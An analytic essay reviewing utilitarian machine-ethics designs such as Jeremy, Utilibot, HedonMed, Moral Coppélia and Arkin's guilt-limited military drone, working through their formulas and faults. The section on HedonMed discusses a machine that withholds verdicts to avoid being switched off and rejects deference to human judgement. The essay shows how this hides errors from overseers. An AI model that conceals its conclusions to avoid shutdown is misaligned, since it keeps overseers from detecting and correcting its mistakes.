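Suppose being woken is unpleasant for a quarter of an hour, while a bad night would last three hours for both father and daughter. Waking him then scores −1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.2. Letting him sleep scores −2 × 3 × 0.2 = −1.2 for each of them, or −2.4 in total, so the two options are no longer tied.

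Jeremy can give dangerous advice because it leaves out duration. A driver who finds her seat belt slightly uncomfortable enters "somewhat displeasurable" and "very likely" for wearing it, which gives a score of −0.8. For leaving it off, she enters "very displeasurable" and "not very likely", which gives −0.4. If she enters only herself as a person affected, Jeremy recommends leaving it off. Including duration would correct this, since an injury can last for years, but the program would still assign every unlikely event a one in five chance.

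### Whether a machine is better off without emotions

Anderson and colleagues claimed that an ideal version of a system like Jeremy would have three advantages over people: strict arithmetic, impartiality and attention to every possible act. The program they wrote has only the first in full. It compares only the acts that the user thinks of, and it is impartial only in treating everyone's numbers alike. A father who can't bear to see his son cry may enter a cancelled trip as "very displeasurable" for the boy and a broken wrist as "somewhat displeasurable" for a neighbour. Jeremy will then calculate correctly from ratings that favour his son.

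In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), Michael and Susan Anderson responded to the objection that machines can't make ethical decisions because they lack emotions and so can't appreciate anyone else's. They said that people often get carried away by emotion and behave unethically, and repeated their point about favouritism. They thought a machine could probably learn to perceive human emotions and include them in its calculations without having any itself.

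On this argument, a machine doesn't need emotions and may avoid some mistakes by lacking them. That doesn't mean an ethical machine should not have emotions. If a builder could give it equal sympathy for everyone, the complaint about favouritism would not apply, and the builder would have to ask whether the sympathy improved the machine's choices.

Susan Anderson had long objected to researchers who try to reproduce human thinking, and even human values, in machines. "We are not ideal beings!" she said in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), and she warned that AI built on a human model could take on self-centredness and loyalty to one's own group.

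A calculation can also be unfair without any emotion, as another of her examples shows. Suppose a health service records only whether it has offered people a vaccine, and finds that fewer members of minority communities accept. The figures leave out these communities' legitimate past concerns, whether anyone has tried to answer them, and whether the offer was made over the internet, which many people don't have. A machine working from these figures would treat everyone's numbers alike and still misrepresent the situation. Susan Anderson thought that people must supply the data and that ethicists were more likely to insist on getting it right.

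The claim that lack of emotion is an advantage also compares real people with an ideal machine. A fairer test would give a person and a working machine the same information and compare how much good their choices did. Jeremy can't take this test on its own, because a person must first tell it how everyone will feel.

### Why the Andersons gave up act utilitarianism

Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with expert ethicists' intuitions. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet the first three requirements but not the last. For example, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

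MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whose patient has refused treatment, is based on the ethics of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. He held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty takes priority, so the program learned one from cases on which ethicists agree. It rates each option from −2 to 2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. This gives 18 possible cases, and the program needed only four of them to find a principle that covered the rest. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or mean a severe loss of benefit.

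In one of the training cases, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. The ethicists say the health worker should accept his decision. An act-utilitarian program would probably recommend trying again to persuade him, since another conversation would cause a few minutes' annoyance and might save many years of life.

An act utilitarian can question the test that her theory failed. Hare, for instance, explained people's horror at killing the innocent as the product of good training that leads them to the wrong answer in rare cases. If ethicists' intuitions also come partly from trained feelings, then those feelings shaped MedEthEx, which has no emotions but learned from cases to copy ethicists' judgements.

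In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson allowed that utilitarians might be right that net good is the only thing that matters ethically, but he thought that dividing it into more features could help explain a decision. The researchers also kept one aspect of hedonistic act utilitarianism by considering intensity, duration and the number of people affected when judging how far an act satisfies or violates a duty.

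### Utilibot

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a household robot that would get most of its information from sensors rather than from a user. Cloos sketched the design but did not build it. The robot would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen countertop without injuring its owner, and would respond if the owner had a heart attack or stroke. The owner would wear a wireless monitor that measured heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and oxygen.

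The software has four parts:

1. The User Network estimates the owner's health from the monitor, symptoms and medical history. It contains, for example, the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure.
2. The Environment Network does the same for household dangers, such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor, and marks them on a map of the house.
3. The Decision Network adds the acts open to the robot and the utility of their possible outcomes. The scale runs from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for perfect vital signs, and a temperature of 104°F might score −800.
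4. The Planner works out the best act for every state the robot might enter, so that it can choose a whole course of action.

The Planner also handles urgency. Cloos wanted the robot to accept more risk in an emergency, so he proposed a large negative reward for every state other than reaching the owner or the phone. As an invented example, suppose the robot can get to the phone in one step through a cluttered hallway, with a 10 per cent chance of an accident that carries a penalty of 50, or in four steps by a clear route. If each step normally carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 6 for the hallway and 4 for the clear route, so the robot takes the clear route. If a stroke raises the penalty for each step to 100, the totals become 105 and 400, so the robot goes through the hallway.

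This does part of what fright does for the driver who brakes when she sees a ball in the road. It could count as a very simple functional affect, since it evaluates the situation and changes what the robot does. But the designer has to decide beforehand which situations are emergencies, whereas fright can also respond to a danger that nobody listed.

Cloos regarded emotion-like states as a hazard. Other researchers had used "frustration" to make a robot abandon its task and "anger" to make it warn a person to leave it alone. He worried that such a robot might learn to threaten people if it also learned by imitating them and lived in a home where someone abused it. That is a good reason to be careful with anger, but it has little bearing on sympathy or guilt.

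The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that robots couldn't obey a rule against harming people, because they lack the perception to apply ideas such as injury and harm. Cloos answered that a robot can act morally without understanding moral principles if its designer turns those principles into something measurable. But the robot will then protect only what it measures. If it monitors vital signs, for example, it may miss that its owner is lonely or humiliated.

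He planned to deal with this in later versions. Utilibot 2.0 would measure pleasure and pain, partly through a questionnaire, and Utilibot 3.0 would consider a second person. The first version would consider only its owner, so it would not be fully act-utilitarian. In the painkiller case, leaving out the daughter reversed the answer.

Critics had objected that no machine can trace all the consequences of an act for everyone. Cloos replied that they had mistaken the utilitarian criterion of rightness for a decision procedure. He kept the criterion but had the robot decide by using probabilities to estimate expected utility. This is a good answer in principle, but the results still depend on what the designer puts in. Cloos's robot would give aspirin to a person having a stroke. Some strokes are bleeds in the brain, which aspirin can make worse, so the robot might recognise the stroke correctly,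 follow its plan exactly and still harm its owner.

### HedonMed

Lucas and Comstock made the most direct case for an act-utilitarian machine in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*. They describe an imaginary medical agent, HedonMed, and defend it as follows:

1. People have a single overriding duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare.
2. Whatever duties people have, artificial agents have too, and no others.
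3. So the single overriding duty of an artificial agent is also to satisfice expected welfare.

To satisfice is to choose something good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose HedonMed has found a treatment plan worth 9 units of welfare. A plan worth 10 exists, but finding it would take an hour and lower the patient's welfare by 2. Searching would yield only 8, so HedonMed should use the plan it has. Satisficing agrees with act utilitarianism here because the welfare lost by searching is one of the consequences.

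Their definition is harder to apply. They call a decision adequate if it "leads to overall gains in happiness for some without costing anyone unhappiness". Many medical decisions cause someone some unhappiness. The care robot must either disturb the old man or risk a bad night for him and his daughter, so neither act would be adequate. Elsewhere they say that such agents will have only the duty to produce the greatest good, which is the ordinary act-utilitarian standard and would settle the case.

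They defend the second premise by asking what further duties a machine could have. The only plausible one they can think of is a duty always to defer to human judgement, which they reject because human judgement is prone to prejudice. An act utilitarian might still want a machine to defer when people know more than it does. She needn't call this an extra duty, since deferring may be the procedure that does the most good. They admit that the first premise assumes a controversial theory, and they don't try to prove it.

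Lucas and Comstock contrast HedonMed with EthEl, the Andersons' design for a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. EthEl balances duties and, as Lucas and Comstock understand it, never overrides a fully autonomous patient. HedonMed gives weight to autonomy only because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives, and on rare occasions it will override a patient for her welfare. At first the two would give similar answers, because experts would set the starting values of both. HedonMed's answers could change as it gathered more information, even if the new ones conflicted with accepted duties.

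If HedonMed's internal clock shows that it will run out of time to finish a calculation, it falls back on everyday rules of the kind that Hare wanted people to learn. It keeps calculating and replaces the rule with its final answer once it has one, without treating the rule as a precedent.

In one example, a hospice patient is deciding whether to take morphine. He calculates that it will greatly improve his welfare. A relative objects that it will dull his mind, spoil his last days, weaken his character and set a bad example. Others answer that she is making many assumptions and underestimating his pain, and that addiction hardly matters over so short a time. Nobody can settle the facts, and the patient is confused. He may fall back on rules such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes" and accept the morphine.

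The rules give a sensible answer, but someone has to choose which rules apply. The relative could cite others, such as avoiding addictive drugs or listening to one's family. The patient's problem is that people disagree about how much each consequence matters. He has enough time, and calculating faster would not resolve that disagreement.

### Verdicts that would get the machine switched off

HedonMed has one feature that looks like a conscience. If it calculates that a verdict would seem so inhumane that everyone involved would agree to unplug it, it has a decisive reason not to give that verdict. Lucas and Comstock say this restraint is necessary for HedonMed's survival. They hope that over time it will learn enough about public opinion to persuade experts to accept some of its less familiar conclusions.

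Much of this follows from the welfare formula. Suppose an unpopular verdict would do 10 units more good than the conventional one, but carries a 5 per cent chance that the hospital will switch HedonMed off and lose 1,000 units of future benefit. The expected loss of 50 units outweighs the gain of 10, so HedonMed should give the conventional verdict. It doesn't need to value its own existence, because the loss falls on future patients. Michael Anderson similarly said that EthEl's duty to maintain itself doesn't mean it has moral status, only that it must keep working to help its user.

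This is prudence, and it works like the love of reputation that Bentham ranked below good-will. It restrains the machine only as far as other people are likely to find out what it does. If HedonMed calculates that giving a difficult patient too little pain relief would free the nurses to help others, and that nobody would notice, the risk of being switched off gives it no reason to hold back. A nurse with normal sympathy would be just as reluctant to undertreat the patient whether or not anyone would notice.

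Prudence also depends on what the people in charge find inhumane. If the staff on a ward despised drug addicts, HedonMed could neglect those patients without risk, but insisting on better treatment for them would be risky.

The feature can even make errors harder to find. If HedonMed had a misplaced minus sign, like the faulty care robot, its most shocking verdicts would be the best warning of the error. A machine that withholds such verdicts to keep running would keep that warning from the people who could repair it.

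Lucas and Comstock could keep the useful part of their idea by changing what HedonMed does when it predicts that everyone will recoil from a verdict. It could treat the prediction as evidence of a mistake, report the verdict and ask people to check it. People's moral feelings would then partly make up for the machine's lack of them. This would require more deference to human judgement than Lucas and Comstock seem to want, though they already allow people's reactions to stop HedonMed from giving a verdict.

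### Rules without reluctance

William Bauer also based a machine on Hare's two levels. His proposed agent has a set of established moral rules and a utility calculator. He thought this would work better than a machine modelled on virtue ethics, which Don Howard and Ioan Muntean had proposed, or one that calculated utility for every decision.

In Hare's theory, though, people hold moral rules as dispositions rather than as a list. Lucas and Comstock quote the philosopher Gary Varner, who says that people who have properly internalised such rules are disposed "to judge, react emotionally, and act accordingly". Such people are also reluctant to break a rule, even when clear thinking shows that breaking it would do more good. A table of rules doesn't include this reluctance, and HedonMed lacks it too, because its final calculation always replaces the rule.

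Reluctance to break a rule is useful because real exceptions are rare. Suppose a machine faces 10,000 situations covered by the rule against hiding a patient's medicine, and hiding it is best in 100 of them. If the machine detects 95 per cent of these exceptions and wrongly reports an exception in 5 per cent of the other cases, it will report 95 real exceptions and 495 false ones. If it breaks the rule every time it reports an exception, it will be wrong about five times out of six, even though it classifies 95 per cent of all cases correctly.

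A builder can correct for this by requiring a margin of benefit before the machine breaks a rule, but someone must set that margin for each rule. It should be large where mistakes are common or harmful, and small where keeping the rule can do serious harm. People learn something like these margins from their upbringing, though often badly.

Emotional reactions also extend beyond the rules that produced them. A nurse who learned as a child not to humiliate people may be uncomfortable when a colleague films a confused patient for fun, even if no rule she knows mentions filming. A rule table would not cover the filming until someone added an entry. A machine could learn to generalise from examples, but its behaviour would then depend on that learning as well as on the table and the calculator. Other designers have put emotion into the calculation itself, as in the Moral Coppélia system.

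### Calculation and estimation

In *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022), Silviya Serafimova compared Bauer's machine with Howard and Muntean's. She concluded that both raise serious problems, though in different ways, and traced them to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning. Hare's two levels offer one example of the difficulty. He was describing a person whose upbringing gives the rules their force and who has to judge when to set them aside, whereas Bauer's builder must supply that judgement separately.

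In an earlier paper, *Whose morality?*, Serafimova (2020) considered the Andersons' act utilitarianism along with a Kantian design and the virtue-based one. She argued that an intelligent agent may function well in matters of knowledge without being a moral agent in the way people are. She also distinguished calculation from moral estimation.

In the run of Jeremy above, the user estimated that a night in pain would be "very displeasurable" and was "not very likely", and the program multiplied −2 by 0.2 to get −0.4. All the difficulty was in the estimates, and an error in them would make the answer wrong even if the program multiplied correctly.

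Some of a machine's estimates are about facts. For example, people can check its estimate of how much pain the old man will feel against what he says the next morning. Other estimates depend on moral theory, such as whether his wish not to be disturbed matters apart from any pleasure or pain. More accurate perception won't answer that question, which people with feelings also have to answer.

Lucas and Comstock offer two examples of putting numbers on welfare. In one, a doctor asks a patient to rate her pain from 1 to 10. The question seems strange, but with some encouragement she usually gives a number or a range that satisfies her. In the other, John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George has every reason to be offended, because John seems not to understand what friendship is. A welfare calculator could include George's hurt only if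 it could predict that the offer would make things worse. John's estimate failed because he didn't know what his lateness meant to George.

The builders' best reply is that they never claimed to be building a machine that does everything a moral person does. Following the philosopher James Moor, Susan Anderson distinguished a full ethical agent from an explicit ethical agent, which works out what to do from ethical principles it represents. She and Michael Anderson were trying to build only an explicit ethical agent. Anderson and colleagues also thought it best to begin with programs that advise people, partly because people can supply the information such programs lack. If a program gives better advice than the person would have reached alone, it is useful even if the person makes all the moral estimates. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reviewed the arguments on both sides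 and concluded that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly.

Machines can also take over some of the estimating. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* describes a "consequence engine" that simulates a robot's possible acts to predict their consequences. This helps estimate the probabilities in the welfare formula, but someone still has to say how good or bad each outcome would be.

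So the designs show mainly that a machine can do the utilitarian sum once someone has supplied the numbers. They differ in how many of those numbers must come from people:

| Design | Acts to compare | Probabilities | Value of outcomes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | The user lists them | The user picks one of three levels | The user picks one of five levels | Working program |
| Utilibot 1.0 | Its designer supplies a library of tasks | It combines sensor readings with medical statistics | Its designer sets a scale of vital signs | Proposal |
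| HedonMed | It finds the adequate ones itself | It uses the information it has gathered | Experts set the first values, which later change | Proposal |

HedonMed would need the least help from people in each case, but Lucas and Comstock say the technology it requires doesn't yet exist. Until it does, they recommend building machines that follow the everyday rules by default.

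## Designs that add emotion to the calculation

Some designers added emotion to the calculation because they wanted machines to respond to trolley cases as people do. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she should. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path, and most people think that would be wrong. If its user entered only the deaths, Jeremy would recommend the push as well as the turn, because the totals are the same.

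*Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, describes a program that scores each act on how moral it is, how well it serves the program's own goals, and what emotional state it will leave the program in. The program chooses an act based on the weighted total of these scores. Its emotions are simulated, so they are functional affect.

### The morality score

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, tested the moral part of the program on its own. It has three goals, which come from medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. They gave autonomy a weight of 1, avoiding harm 0.74 and doing good 0.52. For each act, the program also has a belief about each goal, a number from −1 if the act works fully against the goal to 1 if it fully serves it. The score is

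Morality(*a*) = Σ belief that *a* serves the goal × weight of the goal, summed over the goals.

Pontier and Hoorn took six cases from a book on medical ethics by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In each one, a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. One patient has an irrational fear of medicine and refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life. Trying again scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other two goals, which have weights of 0.74 and 0.52, so its total is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal scores −0.76, so the health worker should try again.

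| Why the patient refuses | What the treatment offers | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear of medicine | Probably saves his life | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
| Long-standing religious beliefs | Probably saves his life | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
| Long-standing religious beliefs | Prevents minor complications | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| False rumours about the medicine | Relieves some symptoms of a virus | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
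| He is convinced he doesn't have cancer | A few more months of life | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| He is resigned to being an outcast | Removes a large growth from his face | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

These scores are calculated from the weights, and a few of the printed ones differ by up to 0.04. With the weights alone, accepting would have scored 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26 for the religious man whose life is at stake, and the program would have tried again. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any act that fully respects autonomy. With this rule, all six verdicts agree with the ethicists.

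No other set of positive weights would have made the rule unnecessary. Write *a*, *n* and *b* for the weights of autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. To try again with the man who denies his cancer, the program needs

−0.5*a* + 0.5*n* + 0.5*b* > 0.5*a* − 0.5*n* − 0.5*b*, which means *n* + *b* > *a*.

To accept the religious man's refusal of the life-saving antibiotic, it needs

*a* − *n* − *b* > −0.5*a* + *n* + *b*, which means *n* + *b* < 0.75*a*.

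The two claims can't both be true. Anderson and colleagues had already argued that simple weights can't express how duties relate to one another, and these two cases support that argument.

The six correct answers are weak evidence that the program would judge new cases well. Pontier and Hoorn took both the beliefs and the verdicts from the ethicists' analysis, and they chose the order of the weights to match a consensus in medical ethics. One verdict would also change if doing good had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52, and the program would then leave alone the man with the growth on his face.

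Pontier and Hoorn regard the morality score as an estimate of how an act affects total utility. They think working out every consequence for everyone would take too much computation, so the program follows duties instead. But the score adds up duties, not pleasures and pains. The 2 extra points for autonomy, for example, don't correspond to anything anybody feels. The lowest possible score for avoiding harm is also −1, which one patient's probable death already receives, so five deaths can't score lower. A builder would have to change the scale before the program could count lives in a trolley case.

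A later version, which Pontier and colleagues describe, moves further from pleasure by dividing autonomy into two parts. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice:

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

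Suppose an addict who is free from interference scores 0.9 for information, 0.4 for cognitive functioning and 0.5 for reflection. His autonomy is 0.18. Compulsory treatment halves his freedom for some months, which lowers his autonomy to 0.09. If he is then free again, with cognitive functioning of 0.9 and reflection of 0.8, his autonomy rises to about 0.65. Pontier and colleagues report that the program agreed with Dutch courts about when such coercion is justified. Its calculation of autonomy doesn't include his happiness.

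### The expected emotional state

The emotional part starts with beliefs about how strongly each act will produce each emotion. Pontier and colleagues give the example of an agent that believes shoplifting will produce excitement at a level of 0.6. Because emotions take time to change, the program mixes this figure with the present level:

Expected emotion = (1 − *k*) × level the act produces + *k* × present level,

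where *k* is the share of the present emotion that persists. If the agent's excitement is now 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, the expected level is 0.4.

The program then compares the expected level of each emotion with a desired level:

Emotional score(*a*) = 1 − Σ weight of the emotion × gap between desired and expected level.

If excitement is the only emotion and has a weight of 1, an agent with a target level of 0.7 gives shoplifting a score of 0.7, while an agent with a target of 0, or perfect calm, gives it 0.6. This part therefore measures how close the agent will come to its target state, so it doesn't measure pleasure either. It is nearer to a preference theory of welfare than to hedonism.

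The total, which Pontier and colleagues call expected satisfaction, is

Total(*a*) = *w*ₘ × morality + *w*ᵤ × self-interest + *w*ₑ × emotional score.

The self-interest score has the same form as the morality score, with the agent's own goals in place of the moral ones.

### When emotion reverses the verdict

Suppose morality has a weight of 0.6 and emotion 0.4, and self-interest is the same whatever the machine does. Saving five people instead of one gives acting a lead of 0.4 on morality in both trolley cases. Turning the trolley is unpleasant and scores 0.2 worse on emotion than doing nothing. Pushing the stranger scores 0.7 worse. (These numbers are illustrative.)

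| Act | Morality | Emotion | Advantage of acting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08 | 0.16 | Act |
| Push the stranger | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.4 × −0.7 = −0.28 | −0.04 | Refrain |

More generally, let M be the lead that acting has on morality and E the amount by which it is worse on emotion. When self-interest is equal, emotion reverses the verdict if

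*w*ₑE > *w*ₘM, or E > (*w*ₘ / *w*ₑ) × M.

With these weights, E must be greater than 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If acting also scores U higher on self-interest, *w*ᵤU is added to morality's side, and the feeling must be even stronger.

The emotional score, E, runs from 0 to 1, and a builder can use this limit to protect the most important moral verdicts. If the moral score has a weight of 0.6 and the emotional score a weight of 0.4, no emotion can reverse a moral lead of two thirds or more.

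The condition also shows that the trolley cases do little to determine the right weights. If the weights of morality and emotion add up to 1, the machine will refuse to push if emotion's weight is above 0.4 / 1.1, or about 0.36, and will turn the trolley if it is below 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Any emotion weight between these gives the usual human answers.

Pontier and colleagues say that affect can explain why people judge the two cases differently. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had proposed that the thought of pushing someone engages people's emotions more, and had supported this with brain imaging. Pontier and colleagues think the difference is that the stranger on the bridge is standing close by. On either explanation, someone has to tell the program that pushing feels worse. The formula then uses this to reach the answer people give, but it doesn't explain where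 the feeling comes from.

Wilson and Scheutz, in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, report a suggestion from John Mikhail, who studies moral judgement, that people may feel bad about pushing the stranger because they have already judged it wrong. If so, the program counts the same judgement twice when it adds their distress to its morality score.

Wilson and Scheutz reproduced people's judgements of several trolley cases, including these two, without using emotion. Their model adds up the utility of everything that happens, but first multiplies the utility of anything the agent uses as a means to its goal. Suppose the four extra survivors are worth 4 and a push is worth −1. Simple addition gives 3, which favours pushing. If the model multiplies the push by 6 because it is a means of stopping the trolley, the result is −2. Turning the trolley uses nobody as a means,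 so the verdict on turning it stays the same. Two quite different mechanisms can therefore produce the human answers, so Moral Coppélia's success with the trolley cases doesn't show that emotion produces those answers in people.

### Predicting criminal choices

The largest test of Moral Coppélia had 153 participants. They read four scenarios and estimated how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in each. They also rated how risky the choice seemed and how bad it would make them feel, and researchers measured how honest and humble they were.

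Pontier and colleagues matched each participant with a simulated agent. The participant's honesty and humility determined how much weight the agent gave to morality, and the agent divided the rest between emotion and self-interest, which was represented by perceived risk. The researchers adjusted the settings to fit half of the participants and then predicted the others' choices, with an error they describe as relatively low. The full model predicted better than versions that used morality, self-interest or emotion alone.

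Testing the model on people it had not been fitted to is a strength, because a model with more parameters can always fit old data more closely. But the participants only estimated what they would do, and they supplied the emotional ratings themselves, so the study doesn't show that a machine could predict how someone will feel.

It also measured how well the model predicted people's choices, so correctly predicting a bad choice counted as a success. Such a model might warn a robot that its owner is about to steal something. But a robot that used the model to make its own decisions would be about as honest as the people the model was based on.

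Pontier and Hoorn recognized that different machines need to give morality different weights. They thought the moral part should always determine a medical adviser's final decision, while a companion robot could give morality a little less weight. They pointed out that people often like naughty characters in entertainment and may find perfect ones boring.

### Whether the total is still utilitarian

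Moral Coppélia's emotional score concerns the agent's own state. If the agent feels nothing, the score doesn't represent anyone's welfare, and a machine that refuses to push the stranger because of it lets four more people die. If the agent does feel something, its distress counts like any other harm, but only in proportion to how bad it is. In the footbridge example, the emotional score outweighs four lives, while Jim's remorse, counted as half as bad as a death, would fall far short of that.

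There is a better defence of the emotional score, which is that it may contain information. Suppose the calculation and the feeling are two separate readings of the same thing, the welfare that acting would gain. Neither is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Write *c* for the calculation's reading and *f* for the feeling's, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the average squared error of each. The most accurate weighted average is

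(*v*₂*c* + *v*₁*f*) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂),

so the less accurate reading gets less weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be correct if the average squared error of the feeling were 1.5 times that of the calculation. In the footbridge case, the calculation would then read 0.4 and the feeling −0.7, and the best estimate would be −0.04. A machine that refused to push for this reason would be following its best estimate of welfare, which is all that act utilitarianism can ask of it.

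A horror of pushing people may carry information, because people who believe they must kill someone to save others are often mistaken. A philosopher can stipulate that the stranger's body will stop the trolley, but on a real bridge the stranger might miss the track, or the five might get clear without help.

This defence requires the builder to choose the weights by checking both readings against how well past acts turned out. Pontier and colleagues instead fitted theirs to people's choices. If most people hesitate for bad reasons, a machine with those weights will hesitate too. Whether the formula is act-utilitarian therefore depends on how its weights are chosen.

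Pontier and Hoorn also suggested that an intuition against killing raises total utility. They thought that people probably can't approve of killing one person to save five without becoming more willing to approve of other killings. This argument resembles Hare's defence of Jim's horror, and it is plausible for people. But pushing one man off a bridge won't necessarily make a program more willing to kill in other cases. That depends on whether and how the program learns from its own choices.

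Pontier and Hoorn connected their moral program to a model of emotion partly because Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen had argued in 2010 that even a utilitarian machine may need emotional intelligence, a sense of self and an understanding of other minds. Wallach, Franklin and Allen explored how LIDA, a model of human cognition, could carry out moral reasoning. As Pontier and Hoorn describe it, LIDA collects sensory data and uses existing knowledge to interpret the situation and predict the results of each act. The moral version was not fully implemented when they wrote.

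The same test applies to LIDA. If its emotions helped it detect that the old man was in pain and predict how he would react to being woken, they would improve its estimate of his welfare, and it could still choose the act with the best total. If they also made it favour some acts regardless of that total, it would no longer be an act-utilitarian machine.

### Emotion inside the utilities

Emotion can also enter through the values that a machine gives to outcomes. In the second part of their work, Wilson and Scheutz multiplied each utility by a number for empathy. They wanted to explain an experiment in which people were told the age of the person on the side track and how closely related they were. For a relative, the multiplier is

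1 + *c* × genetic relatedness,

where *c* sets how much kinship matters. Relatedness is 0 for a stranger, 0.125 for a cousin and 0.5 for a son. A two-year-old gets a further multiplier, because people have a strong urge to protect small children.

If *c* is 10, a son's death counts as much as the deaths of six strangers, so a father will not turn the trolley onto his son to save five people. He will turn it onto an adult cousin, because the cousin's death counts as much as the deaths of 2.25 strangers. This may describe fathers accurately, but it breaks the utilitarian rule that equal harms to different people count equally.

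The father's grief does belong in the total, as a separate loss. Suppose each death counts as a loss of 100 and the father's suffering if his son died would add 80. Turning the trolley then causes a loss of 180 and leaving it alone causes a loss of 500, so the utilitarian answer is to turn it. The strangers' families will grieve too, which makes the difference larger. Using the father's grief to multiply the importance of his son's life instead leads to the opposite verdict.

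The multiplier for a two-year-old is easier to defend. A small child usually has more years to lose than an adult, and the higher number could be a rough estimate of that. But then a 20-year-old should also get a higher number than a 70-year-old, and Wilson and Scheutz give an extra multiplier only to the two-year-old.

Augmented utilitarianism is a proposal to include the affect of whoever perceives an act in the utility function. Suppose someone pushes a man in front of a train to save five others, and a woman watching from the platform is horrified. On one reading of the proposal, her horror counts as an unpleasant experience, which an ordinary hedonistic calculation already includes. On the other, her horror lowers the value of the outcome itself, so the same act can have a different value for each observer. If the four extra survivors are worth 4, and one observer's reaction counts as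 −1 and another's as −6, the push is worth 3 from the first observer's position and −2 from the second's. Classic utilitarianism doesn't allow this, because it holds that an outcome has the same value whoever judges it.

If a designer adds up all the observers' reactions and counts them only as experiences, the result is the ordinary hedonistic total, which favoured expelling the minority in Williams's town.

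### Guilt in a military robot

Ronald Arkin, who thinks that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers, has also designed one with an emotion. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe simulated military aircraft with two ethical components. One, the governor, checks every shot in advance and blocks any that would break the laws of war. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stops the attack because the cemetery is protected.

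The other component, the adaptor, deals with mistakes. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it expected with the damage it caused. If the difference is above a set threshold, a variable called guilt goes up. Criticism from the robot's operators can also raise it. Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

Guilt = *a* × (β − θ).

Here β is the weighted sum of the things that went wrong, plus an adjustment by the operator. The robot's guilt threshold is θ. The scaling factor *a* runs from 0 to 1 and can be lower when the mission is more important.

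In their example, the robot drops a guided bomb and expects to harm no civilians. It kills two and badly damages a nearby building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Going one level over the civilian casualties that the target's importance allows adds 50, and going one level over the allowed damage to buildings adds 25. The threshold and the operator's adjustment are both 0 in this case and *a* is 0.75, so

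Guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until at 100 it can only do reconnaissance. A second mistake of the same size would bring guilt to 115.5. Guilt can't fall during a mission, and only an operator who takes responsibility can override it. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism works. They state that the robot doesn't experience guilt as a person might, so there is no suffering to weigh against its benefits.

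This variable is a poor measure of harm. Of the 77 points in the brackets, 75 come from deaths and damage exceeding what the target's importance allowed. If the target had been important enough to allow them, the same deaths and damage would have added at most 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, though the deaths would have been just as bad for the people who died and their families. Friendly casualties have an infinite weight, so the death of a single allied soldier disarms the robot. No impartial calculation of welfare would treat soldiers and civilians so differently.

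A high guilt value is a useful sign that the robot's damage estimates are unreliable. Suppose one robot in twenty has a faulty damage estimator. A faulty estimator underestimates the damage from half of all attacks, while a sound one does so for one attack in twenty. After one underestimate, the chance that the robot is faulty rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent, and after two in a row it is about 84 per cent. A robot that stops using its bombs after one underestimate and all its other weapons after a second is responding roughly in line with these probabilities. Its response is cruder because guilt never falls, whereas a long run of accurate estimates should restore some confidence. But a robot with a faulty estimator is in a bad position to decide that it has recovered.

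So far, emotion has had a place in an act-utilitarian machine only where it represented someone's welfare or improved an estimate of it. Guilt of this kind does neither, but it limits how much harm a wrong estimate can do, which a utilitarian also has reason to want. The adaptor doesn't correct the estimator, which may be just as wrong about the next attack.

Suppose the care robot gives the old man the wrong tablet twice in a week, and its guilt then makes it leave all medicines to a nurse. If it would have made five more mistakes, each lowering his welfare by 10, and waiting for the nurse lowers it by 30 in total, the guilt leaves him better off by 20. Like the distress alarm, this guilt sometimes overrides the robot's calculation, and an act utilitarian can accept both if the results are better overall.

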